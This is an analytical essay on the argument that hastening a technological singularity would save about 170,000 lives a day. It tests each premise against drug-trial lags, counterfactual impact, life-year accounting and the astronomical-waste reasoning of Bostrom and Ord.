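# Counting the lives saved by hastening a technological singularity: the expected-value argument and its sensitivity to speculative probabilities

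## The argument in outline and where it came from

A technological singularity is a rapid transformation of the world by machine intelligence far beyond human level. Many people who expect one think that, if it went well, it would bring cures for aging and nearly every disease. Some of them conclude that, because people die every day, bringing the singularity forward by even a short time would save a great many lives. One early champion of this argument now thinks that acting on it would kill everyone.

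1. About 170,000 people die each day.
2. A singularity that goes well would stop most of those deaths.
3. So each day of hastening saves about 170,000 lives, or about two per second.

Hastening the singularity means making it arrive earlier than it otherwise would, by any amount. In this argument, a life saved is a person who would have died before the singularity but instead lives to benefit from it.

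The death toll is the best-established part of the argument. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* puts deaths worldwide at roughly 62 million a year, or about 170,000 a day. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the same daily figure in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), where superintelligence means AI far more capable than any human. Older versions of the argument use 150,000, which was about right when the world had six billion people.

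"Most" can also be given a number. Bostrom assumes that after a successful launch everybody would face roughly the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. Among about 8.2 billion people, that would still be nearly 16,000 deaths a day, so the saving would be closer to 154,000 lives a day. An error of a tenth hardly matters, because other inputs to the argument are uncertain by factors of thousands.

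### Expected value, and whose lives count

Nobody can be sure that a particular effort would hasten a singularity, so the argument usually comes with probabilities attached. The expected value of an act is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose a research project has a 1% chance of bringing a good singularity forward by one day and a 99% chance of changing nothing. Its expected value is

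0.01 × 170,000 + 0.99 × 0 = 1,700 lives.

The 1% is made up, however. If the true chance is one in a million, the same project saves an expected 0.17 lives. The calculation also omits any chance that the project does harm. Including a one-in-a-million chance that it leads to the deaths of all 8.2 billion people alive adds 8,200 expected deaths, which makes the result heavily negative.

Killing everyone would be an existential catastrophe, a term that covers both human extinction and the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. A tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow might qualify even if everyone survived it. How bad such a catastrophe is compared with 170,000 ordinary deaths a day depends on which of two moral views one holds. On the person-affecting view, acts matter only for their effects on people who exist or will exist anyway. On the impersonal view, possible future people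 count too, so creating good lives adds value.

If humanity went extinct, someone with the person-affecting view would count the years lost by 8.2 billion people, most of whom would have died within several decades anyway. Someone with the impersonal view would also count everybody who would have lived afterwards, perhaps over millions of years. The daily death toll therefore matters most to people who hold the person-affecting view. On the impersonal view, the survival of the species usually matters far more, and Bostrom had already argued in 2003 that even a very long delay could be worth accepting if it made survival more likely.

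### Yudkowsky for speed, and then against it

The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge did the most to popularize the word "singularity", which he used for a limit on prediction. In his 1993 essay *Technological Singularity*, he described science-fiction writers who felt "an opaque wall across the future" because their most careful extrapolations ended in the unknowable only a short way ahead. This sense of the word fits the hastening argument poorly, because the argument depends on predicting that a singularity would bring cures. It requires something closer to what the statistician I. J. Good called an intelligence explosion, in which a sufficiently smart AI repeatedly improves itself until it far exceeds human ability. It also requires a reason to expect that the result would be good for people.

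Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later helped to found the field of AI safety, at first used "singularity" in Vinge's sense and called for reaching it quickly. In a November 1996 mailing-list post titled *Sites* (Yudkowsky 1996), he announced an essay called *Staring into the Singularity*. He said it explained why discussing life after the singularity was futile and offered an interim meaning of life: "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" These two ideas are in tension, since anyone in a hurry to reach the singularity presumably has a view of what it will be like.

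Ten days later, in a letter titled *Nanotechnology*, Yudkowsky (1996) estimated when the singularity would happen. He assumed that computers double in power every eighteen months. He put the human brain at 10^17 operations per second and the computers of the day at 10^12, a gap of about 17 doublings, or 25 years. Once computers match human researchers, he argued, each doubling takes eighteen months of the machines' own time, which runs faster after each doubling. The calendar intervals are therefore eighteen months, nine, four and a half and so on, which add up to three years. This put the singularity in about 2025. In the same letter he called these arguments "totally implausible", and he did not estimate the harm a day's delay would do.

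By the end of the decade he had a different reason to hurry. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) set 2010 as the target for completing a self-improving AI, and preferably 2005. He expected nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the molecular scale, to make possible a war that could destroy all intelligent life in the solar system, and he wanted a superintelligence in place before that. This argument for speed does not depend on the daily death toll, and a person with the impersonal view could accept it as readily as anyone else.

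Both reasons appear in *The Singularitarian Principles*, the manifesto Yudkowsky (2000) wrote for supporters of the singularity. He lamented that 150,000 people die every day, and separately held that humanity's best chance of survival lay in creating the singularity "as fast as possible". He argued that leaving the matter to a later generation would give humanity the same fundamental options, but would condemn many people alive when he wrote to die of old age. All four of his grandparents were living, and he wanted them to stay alive. He also thought that trying to enforce a long delay would drive the key research into secrecy, probably in the hands of rogue states or terrorists.

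The argument depends heavily on that remark about the same options. If waiting does nothing to improve the odds, each day of delay only adds deaths, and the calculation stands. If researchers can use the time to make the transition safer, those deaths have to be weighed against the added safety. In 2000, Yudkowsky thought the arrival of superintelligence was more or less inevitable for any species that lasts long enough. He was also strangely relaxed about a bad result. Even then he was not simply counting lives, since he wrote that even a singularity certain to exterminate humanity "might still be a goal that all of humanity could share".

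Yudkowsky gave up the position in stages. In his essay *Raised in Technophilia*, he recalls growing up convinced that people who warned about new technology were nearly always wrong. He still thinks they had a poor record, and cites an estimate that the slow drug approval process in the United States prevents about 5,000 casualties a year by screening out harmful drugs but causes at least 20,000 to 120,000 by delaying good ones. The argument for hastening the singularity has the same form: delay harms more people than haste does, but its victims are harder to see. However, regulators can withdraw a harmful drug, whereas extinction can't be reversed. Yudkowsky writes that until 1997 or 1998 he thought only individual lives were at stake in the future, and that he realized otherwise during an argument over nanotechnology. He then kept his old plan of running "full steam ahead" on AI and changed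 only his reason for it.

The larger break in Yudkowsky's views came in late 2002. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he describes looking back then on his 1997 AI proposals and realizing what they would have done. On his website, he calls everything he produced in 2002 or earlier "completely obsolete", which includes all the calls for speed described above.

Yudkowsky's mature answer to the argument is *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, in an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his 2025 book with Nate Soares. He recalls being an accelerationist for several years before he recognized that alignment, the work of getting an AI to pursue what people actually want, "didn't come free". He and Soares grant that delay would cost lives if superintelligence were safe, but they object that superintelligence "kills exactly the same people" whom the hurry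 was supposed to save.

That reply settles the matter if catastrophe is close to certain. At even odds it doesn't, because a dying patient might reasonably prefer an even chance of a cure to no chance at all, and then someone has to calculate the expected value. Yudkowsky and Soares's second reply, which depends less on their pessimism, is that the sick have other hopes. Biomedical research can continue without superintelligence, narrow AI tools can speed it up, and people near death can have their brains preserved until medicine can revive them. Brain preservation is hard to weigh because nobody has ever been revived this way, so anyone who relies on it is replacing one unverified probability with another. Yudkowsky and Soares also point out that, as far as they know, nobody has asked the sick and dying whether they want to put their families in severe danger for a possible cure. This objection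 is about consent, so a better estimate of the expected value would not answer it.

### Andreessen and Bostrom

The claim that delay causes deaths reached a much wider public in October 2023, when the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. He wrote that any slowing of AI will cause deaths, and he called deaths that a suppressed AI could have prevented a form of murder. He gave examples, including car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire, but made no calculation.

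None of his examples requires a singularity. Better driving software could prevent crashes without any machine that surpasses humans in every area, so the claim is easier to believe, but it also involves far fewer deaths. The World Health Organization estimates that about 1.2 million people a year die on the roads, or some 3,300 a day, which is a fiftieth of the toll in the hastening argument. The word "murder" also adds a judgment about blame that is not part of an expected-value calculation, which counts a death that someone causes and a death that someone fails to prevent as the same loss.

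Bostrom's 2026 paper returns to the question more carefully. He adopts the person-affecting view and allows from the start that launching superintelligence might kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares maintain that if anyone builds it, everyone dies. Bostrom replies that everyone now alive is also on course to die within decades if nobody builds it. He compares the choice to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and concludes that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. But he does not recommend maximum speed throughout. For many settings of his models, it is best to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before deploying it in full.

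### Three claims that people run together

Supporters and critics of hastening often talk past one another because they slide between these:

- The transition to superintelligence would save lives.
- Hastening the transition would save lives.
- A given act hastens the transition.

A person can believe that the transition would save lives but that hastening it would not, as Yudkowsky and Soares do. They would consider it a great tragedy if humanity never created smarter-than-human minds, but they think that rushing would destroy the benefits. Bostrom disagrees with them partly about how likely catastrophe is and partly about how much a delay would improve safety. Both sides accept that a superintelligence on humanity's side could cure diseases. Much of the writing in favor of speed dwells on future medicine, and therefore supports a point that the best-known opponents already accept.

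Showing that a particular act moves the date takes even more evidence. Yudkowsky's 1999 plan is an example. He called it an "interventionist timeline", meant to change the future rather than forecast it, and it included an open-source AI architecture, an industry built around that architecture, and a nonprofit institute to fund the work. The institute was founded in July 2000. Yudkowsky then added a note to the plan saying that much of it had become obsolete, and 2010 passed without a singularity. It would be very hard to establish now whether this work brought the date forward by even an hour.

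The same difficulty arises for present-day acts on a larger scale. A laboratory that publishes a technique one month before a rival would have speeds up that technique by at most a month, and may gain nothing overall if the supply of chips is the bottleneck. A reckless product launch could even delay the singularity by provoking a ban. Andreessen's sentence is about deceleration in general, so anyone who quotes it against a particular bill also needs to show that the bill would delay life-saving technologies, and by roughly how long.

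## From a shifted date to a number of lives, premise by premise

Getting from a shifted date to a number of lives takes several multiplications:

expected lives saved = deaths per day × days of hastening × P(the transition happens) × P(it goes well) × P(it soon ends most deaths) × counterfactual share

P means "the probability that", and each probability assumes that the ones before it came true. The counterfactual share is the part of an apparent acceleration that remains after subtracting what would have happened anyway and what other people's reactions cancel out. Take a project that seems to bring a singularity one day closer, and suppose the last four factors are 0.5, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1:

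170,000 × 1 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 3,400 lives.

These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured any of the last four. None is especially pessimistic, but together they reduce the headline figure by 98%. It is also easy to count the same doubt twice. If "goes well" already includes curing most diseases, the third probability should be 1, which doubles the answer to 6,800.

The formula still leaves out the deaths that a catastrophe would cause, which need their own calculation.

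### Whether there is a date to move

The formula treats the transition as happening on a single day. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, rejects the idea that AI would transform the world in seconds or days, because hardware takes time to build and experiments take time to run. Bostrom likewise allows that there may be no single launch, only a long series of advances and deployments. A gradual transition complicates the argument's wording more than its arithmetic, because the argument only requires death rates to fall earlier, and a gradual decline can also come earlier.

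Hastening the transition by a day saves about a day's deaths whether it comes in 2035 or 2085. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *A general framework for evaluating aging research. Part 1*, makes the same point about a cure for aging and concludes that anyone calculating the benefit can ignore the debate over timelines. That goes a little too far, because a longer wait makes it more likely that a war intervenes or that some other advance ends most deaths first.

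"Goes well" also has to mean more than the AI doing what its makers want. If a small group controlled a superintelligence and kept the cures for itself, hastening its arrival would save almost nobody.

### Whether trials and delivery cancel the gain

Suppose a superintelligence designs a cure for aging within a week. Companies would still need years to test it, make billions of doses and distribute them. A natural objection is that having the design a day earlier would not get the cure to people any sooner.

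A lag between the discovery of a cure and its delivery to patients mostly wouldn't change the number of lives saved by hastening the singularity. If the lag is ten years whenever the cure appears, a cure that appears a day earlier reaches patients a day earlier. The lag does change who benefits. Hastening the singularity by a day would save people who would otherwise have died just before the treatment reached them. It would save none of the people who die today, and probably none of those who die in the week before the singularity.

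Slow distribution doesn't shrink the total either. *A general framework for evaluating aging research. Part 1* gives the example of a treatment that reaches a quarter of the population in its first year, half in the second, four fifths in the third and everyone in the fourth. Starting a year earlier prevents an extra 1/4 of a year's deaths in the first year, then 1/4, 3/10 and 1/5. These add up to exactly one year's deaths, the same as if everyone got the treatment at once. In general, let f(t) be the number of deaths per day that the treatment prevents at time t, rising from zero to a ceiling D. Moving the rollout forward by Δ days prevents an additional

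∫ [f(t + Δ) − f(t)] dt = D × Δ

deaths, whatever the shape of the rise.

The proof assumes that an earlier start shifts the curve without changing its shape. The essay calls this a "very solid assumption", but it seems less solid for a singularity. If the number of drug factories and trained nurses in 2040 depends on investments that have nothing to do with AI, a cure that arrives early will take longer to reach patients, and some of the gain will be lost. Delays caused by decisions made at fixed intervals are less of a problem. If a regulator approves drugs only once every 90 days, being a day early usually gains nothing, but one time in 90 it gains 90 days, so the average gain is still a day.

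The result also depends on the ceiling D, the number of daily deaths that the treatment eventually prevents, which may be well below the number it could prevent. The World Health Organization estimates that tuberculosis still kills more than a million people a year, although doctors have had drugs that cure it since the mid-twentieth century. If a cure for aging only ever reached 70% of people, hastening it would save only 70% as many lives. Amodei is more hopeful, and argues that societies generally do use medicines once they exist.

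Speeding up the rollout could also save many lives, without requiring anyone to build a superintelligence sooner. If coverage grows steadily over four years, about two years' worth of preventable deaths occur during the rollout. Cutting the rollout to two years would halve that loss. At today's annual death toll, this would save up to 62 million lives, as many as hastening the singularity by a year.

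### What drug development shows about the lag

Amodei predicts that powerful AI, which he describes as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", would compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten years. He is very skeptical that it could fit a century into one year, since experiments take time and some have to wait for the results of others. He attributes much of the slowness of clinical trials to drugs that barely work, because researchers need huge studies to detect a small benefit. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months, and he thinks about a year per drug is reasonable for treatments that work really well. Even if powerful AI arrived today, his forecast couldn't be fully tested until the 2030s, but there is already some evidence about trials.

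In *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, Ruxandra Teslo, who co-founded a project to make trials easier to run, replies that Amodei confuses how often trials succeed with how fast they go. Her best example is osteoporosis, where experiments on rats predict how drugs will affect people so well that 83.7% of phase III trials succeed, compared with 57.8% across all diseases. (Phase III is the last and largest round of testing before approval.) These trials still typically enroll 10,000 to 16,000 people and follow them for three to five years, because fractures are infrequent and researchers have to wait for enough of them. The cost has driven investors away, and only two candidates remain in late-stage development. Teslo expects aging to be the extreme case, with trials that follow large numbers of people for decades.

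She is probably right about drugs that slow aging a little, but the hastening argument assumes a much stronger treatment. About 5% of 80-year-olds in rich countries die each year. If a treatment gave them the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, then in a one-year trial with 1,000 people in each group, about 50 would die without the treatment and about one with it. The benefit would be clear by the end of the trial. It might well take decades to find out whether the effect lasts, or whether the treatment causes cancer 15 years later, and regulators would have to decide how long to wait while people kept dying.

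So far, AI has mainly sped up the beginning of drug development. In their review *AI in Drug Discovery*, Khairil, Koay and colleagues (2026) put the time saved in early discovery at roughly 30–70%, but found that a drug entering trials still has only about an 8–12% chance of approval. Success rates may have improved in phase I, which mostly tests safety. *The Omics-Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost-Effective Precision Medicine* cites an analysis in which 21 of 24 AI-discovered compounds succeeded at that stage. Only four of ten succeeded in phase II, which tests whether a drug works. That is about the usual rate, but with so few compounds the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 74%. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* notes that many of these programs work on well-understood biology, where safety problems are less likely anyway, so even the phase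 I result is open to dispute.

AI can shorten the work that precedes a drug's trials, but the trials can still take years. Rentosertib treats a disease that scars the lungs, and its developer used AI both to choose the protein it blocks and to design the molecule. According to *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery*, the work before trials took about 18 months, compared with a typical four to five years, and phase I began in 2021. The developer, Insilico Medicine (2026), did not announce the first dose in phase III until September 2026, and AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* gives October 2029 as the estimated date of the main results. AI therefore saved about three years on a drug that will spend about eight in trials. If rentosertib works, patients will still get it about three years sooner than they otherwise would have.

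No AI-discovered drug had full approval in the United States when AIAIAI.FYI last checked, on November 18, 2026. The closest is zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill with a decision due in early 2027. Its discoverers identified it in 2020, and their head of research is reluctant to call it an AI drug. Other candidates have failed, including a treatment for the nerve disease ALS that never got beyond an early trial (Bilodeau, 2026, *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*).

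We can infer little from this record about how good current AI is at biology, because the drugs now in late trials came from the methods of about 2020. But it is evidence against assuming that better molecules automatically lead to quick trials. A lag of ten years or more after the singularity seems quite possible, and it would matter mainly because other things would have more time to intervene.

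### If ordinary medicine gets there first

If ordinary medical progress were going to prevent most deaths anyway, hastening a singularity would save far fewer people.

Gradual progress, however, doesn't have this effect. In a population of constant size, annual deaths roughly equal the population divided by life expectancy. *Fighting Aging as an Effective Altruism Cause* (Turchin, Milova and colleagues, 2018) assumes 10 billion people in 2100 with a life expectancy of 80. If that population were stable, about 125 million people would die each year, or 340,000 a day, which is twice the present toll. People would live longer than they do now, but there would be more of them, and many more would be old. If anything, the formula's 170,000 deaths a day is too low for a late singularity.

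Only something like longevity escape velocity would change this. That is the point at which medical progress adds at least a year to people's remaining life expectancy every year, so that it no longer falls as they age. If biologists reached it before the singularity, they would already have prevented most of the deaths in the formula. In the comments on *A general framework for evaluating aging research. Part 1*, its author expected medicine to defeat aging before AI could automate research. A commenter guessed that most of the gains would come from AI. AI has since advanced so much faster than anti-aging medicine that the commenter's guess now looks better, but a decade of trials after the singularity would give biologists some time to catch up.

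### How much of the acceleration is real

A counterfactual share of 0.1 means a project that seems to save a day really saves 2.4 hours. This share is probably the hardest factor to estimate, because it depends on what other people would have done.

*A general framework for evaluating aging research. Part 1* suggests asking how many years it would take another group to do the same work, and whether some other project would make it redundant. The answers vary widely. Amodei points out that biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes. Anyone who had seen this in 1995 might have brought gene editing forward by more than a decade. Discoveries probably don't go unused for so long in a field where several rich companies are looking for the same things. For an ordinary employee of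 a leading AI company, 0.1 could easily be far too high.

The share can also be more than 1, because an impressive result may attract money and talent to the whole field or frighten rivals into working faster. The date then moves by more than the original project's lead.

Bottlenecks work in the other direction. Amodei compares intelligence to the pilots in an air force, where hiring more hardly helps if there aren't enough planes. If hospitals can run only so many trials at once, an extra promising drug mostly delays another. He thinks greater intelligence would lead to ways around such limits over time, such as laboratory methods that replace some animal experiments. Teslo also gives a discouraging example. Researchers spent 12 years getting bone density qualified as a stand-in for fractures, so that osteoporosis trials could be shorter. Companies held the data separately, few people had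 a reason to pay for the work, and the regulatory process was long and opaque. These problems, rather than the science, caused the delay. A superintelligence could presumably have done the analysis very quickly, but it would still have needed the companies to hand over their data.

### What counts as a life saved

Even with every factor settled, "3,400 lives" is ambiguous. It could mean 3,400 deaths that happen later than they would have, which would count a person who gains six months the same as one who gains six centuries. Public health researchers often count quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where one QALY is a year of life in full health. Saving a life in the usual sense gains perhaps 30 to 80 QALYs.

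If a person's risk of dying stays at 0.1% a year, their remaining life expectancy is about 1,000 years, the figure in *A general framework for evaluating aging research. Part 1*. Bostrom's slightly lower death rate, 0.07% a year, gives about 1,400. He also considers a more modest case, in which superintelligence improves medicine but doesn't solve aging, and average remaining life expectancy rises from 40 years to 60. The table applies each gain to the people saved by one day of hastening. The 20-year gain is only a rough guide for people who would otherwise have died that day, since many of them would be very old.

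| Meaning of "saved" | Gain per person | One day, if everything works | After the four factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A death postponed | any length of time | 170,000 deaths | 3,400 deaths |
| Extra years, with aging unsolved | 20 years | 3.4 million years | 68,000 years |
| A long life at a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 years | 170 million years | 3.4 million years |
| A long life at a yearly risk of 0.07% | 1,400 years | 238 million years | 4.8 million years |

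The choice between 20 years and 1,400 changes the total by a factor of 70. The last column is also favorable to the longer lives because it uses the same 0.5 probability for them as for the smaller improvement, even though predicting that people will live for 1,000 years assumes more than predicting that most of today's deaths will come a couple of decades later.

Writers who agree that the lives saved would be long still disagree about which unit to count them in. The Effective Altruism Forum essay argues for QALYs, so that a life of 1,000 years counts as several ordinary ones. Turchin and colleagues prefer to count lives and years of survival. They argue that if life will become vastly longer and better after some date, ten more years in poor health are worth more than three in perfect health, because they give a better chance of reaching that date. A QALY calculation could include the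 value of that chance, so the dispute may be mostly about accounting method.

A commenter on the essay raised a more serious problem. Many people would rather live to 80 for certain than take a gamble with a 90% chance of dying at 20 and a 10% chance of living to 10,000. The gamble's expected lifespan is 1,018 years, almost 13 times the certain 80. People who refuse it evidently don't value the ten-thousandth year as much as the fiftieth, and for them the lower rows of the table greatly overstate the benefit.

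Any comparison between hastening the singularity and other ways of saving lives should also count the long lives on both sides. If a bed net saves a child from malaria, and the child then has a 50% chance of living to see a cure for aging that gives 1,000 more years, the net adds an expected 500 years on top of an ordinary lifetime. Counting millennia for each life saved by hastening but only 60 years for the child is therefore inconsistent.

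### The same calculation without a singularity

The argument's structure doesn't require AI. *A general framework for evaluating aging research. Part 1* multiplies 36.5 million deaths a year from aging (100,000 a day) by 1,000 QALYs each and by the expected number of years by which a research project brings longevity escape velocity closer. This calculation has the same counterfactual problems. The essay lists artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a person's) among the technologies that could make any aging research redundant.

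Turchin and colleagues instead keep the date fixed and try to keep more people alive until then. In their model, everyone alive in 2100 gets a potentially indefinite life. They consider metformin, a cheap diabetes drug that might slow aging slightly, and assume it would add one year to life expectancy. Of five billion people born in 2020, 2.5 billion would reach 2100 without it. They equate the extra year with a 10% cut in mortality, which they take to mean 10% more survivors, or 250 million people. Each year's delay in starting trials loses 1/80 of these, about 3.1 million lives.

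The step from mortality to survivors is slightly wrong. If half of a group survives to 80, cutting its death rate by 10% at every age raises that share to about 54%, which adds roughly 180 million people. The paper also uses inconsistent inputs. Its abstract assumes three extra years of life, and elsewhere it estimates that a year's delay would lose almost 10 million lives. Turchin and colleagues say they can indicate only the order of magnitude, which seems fair. The assumption that everyone alive in 2100 escapes death matters much more than any of these details, and they have no way to test it.

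Turchin and colleagues cite Bostrom's 2003 work on the cost of delayed technology as an example of similar reasoning, but the metformin case differs from hastening AI in two ways. First, the counterfactual share may be much higher for metformin. The drug is long out of patent, so companies have little reason to pay for a trial, and when Turchin and colleagues wrote, the main proposed trial had only half of the $65 million it needed and had not started. A donor who paid for the rest could fairly claim to have moved the date. Second, if metformin turned out not to work, the people in the trial would have taken a fairly safe drug without benefit, whereas a failed superintelligence could kill everyone.

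The two projects also reduce each other's value. If a superintelligence cures aging in 2045, laboratory work that would have cured it in 2060 saves nobody, although a drug that keeps people alive until 2045 becomes more valuable. If biologists cure aging in 2045 instead, bringing a 2060 singularity forward by a day saves only people who would have died of something else. Adding up the lives saved by both kinds of hastening therefore counts many of the same people twice.

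## Counting future people: speed against the chance of survival

The calculations so far count people who would have existed anyway. On the impersonal view, delay causes a further loss, because a civilization that starts later may have room for fewer people in total. If a singularity would let humanity settle other stars, that loss is enormous. Nick Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste" estimates that settling them one second earlier would add 10^29 lives, but it concludes that anyone who counts future people should put safety far ahead of speed.

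### How many lives a second of delay costs

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, pointed out that stars are already burning with nobody there to use their energy. An advanced civilization could use it to support people, so every year of delay wastes a year of starlight. He estimated how many people this would be for the Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, using three rough figures:

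- The supercluster contains about 10^13 stars.
- Computers powered by one star could perform about 10^42 operations per second.
- A human brain performs about 10^17 operations per second, or fewer.

One star could therefore run 10^42 / 10^17 = 10^25 simulated minds at a time, and 10^13 stars could run 10^38. If a life lasts about a century, each century of delay means 10^38 fewer lives. A century has about 3.2 billion seconds, so each second of delay means 3 × 10^28 fewer lives, or roughly 10^29.

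The least certain input is probably the 10^42 figure, which comes from an unpublished manuscript about planet-sized computers that nobody is close to being able to build. The estimate also assumes that simulated minds would have experiences like ours. Bostrom therefore gives a second estimate that counts only biological people. If about 10^10 of them could live around an average star, the supercluster could hold 10^23, and each second of delay would lose over 10^13 (ten trillion) lives, compared with the two deaths per second in the original hastening argument. He also mentions a much higher estimate, 10^46 lives per century, but sets it aside because no known technology comes close to the efficiency it assumes.

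All these figures assume that the extra lives would be worth living, and that a good life counts equally regardless of when it is lived or how many other people exist. Bostrom thinks the argument still holds if both assumptions are relaxed somewhat. Reaching the stars might take thousands of years after a singularity, but as with drug trials, a lag of fixed length wouldn't change the gain from hastening it.

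### Why Bostrom puts safety first

Bostrom rejects the apparent conclusion that an impartial altruist should work on speed above almost everything else, because what people do now can also affect whether humanity reaches the stars at all. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay we could realistically cause would last years or decades. He calculates that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years.

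To check this, let T be the number of years for which the stars could support people, r the number of lives they support per year, and p the probability that humanity survives to use them. After a delay of d years, the expected number of lives is

p × r × (T − d).

Suppose the delay raises the chance of survival from p to p + s. The gain and the loss are equal when (p + s)(T − d) = pT, so

d = T × s / (p + s).

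With T = 1 billion years, p = 0.99 and s = 0.01, the break-even delay is 10 million years. If the initial chance of survival is 50%, the break-even delay is 19.6 million years. Many stars will burn for much longer than a billion years, so Bostrom's figure is on the low side.

The number of lives per year, r, cancels out of the formula because it multiplies both the loss from delay and the loss from extinction. The comparison between speed and safety therefore depends only on how long the opportunity lasts and how much the odds of survival change. It is the same whether the stars could hold 10^38 simulated people or 10^23 biological ones.

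The break-even risk for hastening is the added risk of catastrophe at which the expected gains and losses are equal. Settling the stars one day earlier gains one day out of a billion years, or one part in 365 billion. If rushing raises the chance of extinction by more than that, it is a mistake on the impersonal view. Nobody can estimate risks that finely, so in practice the question is whether rushing makes extinction more or less likely. Bostrom gave different advice to people with the person-affecting view, who have to be alive to benefit.

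### The galaxies that slip out of reach

Delay lets stars burn unused, and it also reduces the number of galaxies we can reach. The expansion of the universe is carrying distant galaxies away from us, and some that we could reach by setting off today will be unreachable next year.

Cosmologists call the limit the event horizon, which is the distance light leaving now could cover before the end of the universe. The *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) puts it at a redshift of about 1.8, meaning the expansion has stretched light from galaxies at that distance to 2.8 times its original wavelength. Most of the galaxies in the Hubble Deep Field, a long-exposure photograph of a tiny patch of sky, have already crossed it. We see them as they were long ago, and nothing we send now could ever reach them.

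The philosopher Toby Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, distinguishes the observable universe from the affectable universe, the part we could still influence. Only about 5% of the galaxies we can observe are affectable. These number about 20 billion and contain at least 10^21 stars, a hundred million times as many as in Bostrom's supercluster.

Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, estimates that about one part in five billion of the reachable galaxies becomes unreachable each year, or roughly four galaxies. Ord sees no need to hurry, because what matters is the fraction lost. At this rate it would take 50 million years of delay to lose 1% of the reachable galaxies, so by this measure a percentage point in the chance of survival is worth even more delay than Bostrom claimed.

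Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, reached a similar conclusion with less astronomical detail in a 2013 blog post, which the Effective Altruism Forum's encyclopedia entry *Astronomical waste* cites. He reasoned that the universe has existed for about 10 billion years, so it would be surprising if the processes that run it down were destroying much more than one part in 10 billion of its value each year. The expansion of space and the burning of the stars both seem roughly consistent with this. The two estimates differ by a factor of two, but this hardly matters when the expected loss from a 0.1% risk of extinction is millions of times the loss from a year's delay.

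### When bringing everything forward makes things worse

Bostrom grants that speed has some value and argues only that safety has much more. Ord doubts that speed has value at all. He accepts that progress has generally made life better, but argues in *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024) that the effect of having all of it come a year early depends on how humanity ends.

He draws a curve showing how well things are going for humanity at each moment, and the area under it is the total value of the future. Advancing progress by a year shifts the curve a year to the left. If humanity's last day is fixed by something outside its control, such as the death of the sun, the shift removes a year at today's level and adds a year at the final level. But if progress itself leads to the end, perhaps through a weapon that destroys whoever invents it, the end also comes a year early, and nothing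 replaces the year removed at the start.

Suppose humanity has five years left, worth 1, 2, 3, 4 and 4 units.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 14 |
| One year ahead, same end date | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 17 |
| One year ahead, end date moves too | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | none | 13 |

In the second row, humanity gains 3 units, the difference in value between a final year and a present one. In the third row, it loses 1 unit, the value of the year it skipped, even though each of the first three years is better than it would have been. Ord compares this to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps improving, which gets the listener to the best songs sooner but means hearing one fewer song overall.

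Ord, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, gives the general formulas. If v₀ is the value of a year now, vₑ the value of a year at the end, and δ the number of years gained, then for small shifts

change in total value ≈ (vₑ − v₀) × δ if the end date is fixed,

change in total value ≈ −v₀ × δ if the end date moves.

Whether humanity lasts a million years or a billion, a one-year advance is worth about one year, unless a longer future would also be better at its peak. Cutting the near-term risk of extinction is worth a fraction of the entire future, so it becomes more valuable the longer the future might be. Ord calculates that if humanity could last a million years, advancing everything by a year would be about as valuable as raising its chance of surviving the near future by one part in a million. He thinks raising the chance of survival by that much would be much easier.

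Ord does not conclude that progress is bad, but he wants its defenders to answer the objection and suggests some answers himself. The most promising is that the final years may be so good that even a small chance of a fixed end date would make the expected change positive. If q is the probability that the end date is fixed, the expected change is (q × vₑ − v₀) × δ, which is positive whenever q is greater than v₀/vₑ. With the values in the table, q must be above 25%. If final years are ten times as good as present ones, it only has to be above 10%.

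This answer works very well for settling space. Bostrom's biological estimate is that 10^23 people would be alive at once, about 12 trillion times as many as now. If value rises in proportion to population, and humanity keeps those numbers until the end, advancing progress is good in expectation if the chance that the end date is fixed is at least one in 12 trillion. The chance that a civilization spread across many galaxies would last until its stars burned out seems far higher than that. Ord's objection is therefore a much bigger problem for ordinary economic progress than for Bostrom's argument, though Bostrom's reason for preferring safety still applies.

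Economists often avoid the problem by discounting, which means giving later benefits less weight. If each year in the table counts 10% less than the year before, the loss of 1 unit in the third row becomes a gain of about 0.09. Ord finds this troubling because the people at the end still lose a year of life at its best, and the result is positive only because their loss is given less weight.

Other defenders argue that growth keeps societies stable, so a world that stops growing is more likely to collapse. Ord finds this plausible, but points out that it might support speeding up growth from 2% but not from 5%. The argument also doesn't address the worry that faster growth could bring humanity's end sooner. At best, it shows that we have to take that risk to avoid a collapse.

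### The danger of waiting

A better reason for haste on the impersonal view is that each year humanity remains vulnerable carries some risk of extinction. If a singularity would end that risk, reaching it a year earlier would avoid a year of it.

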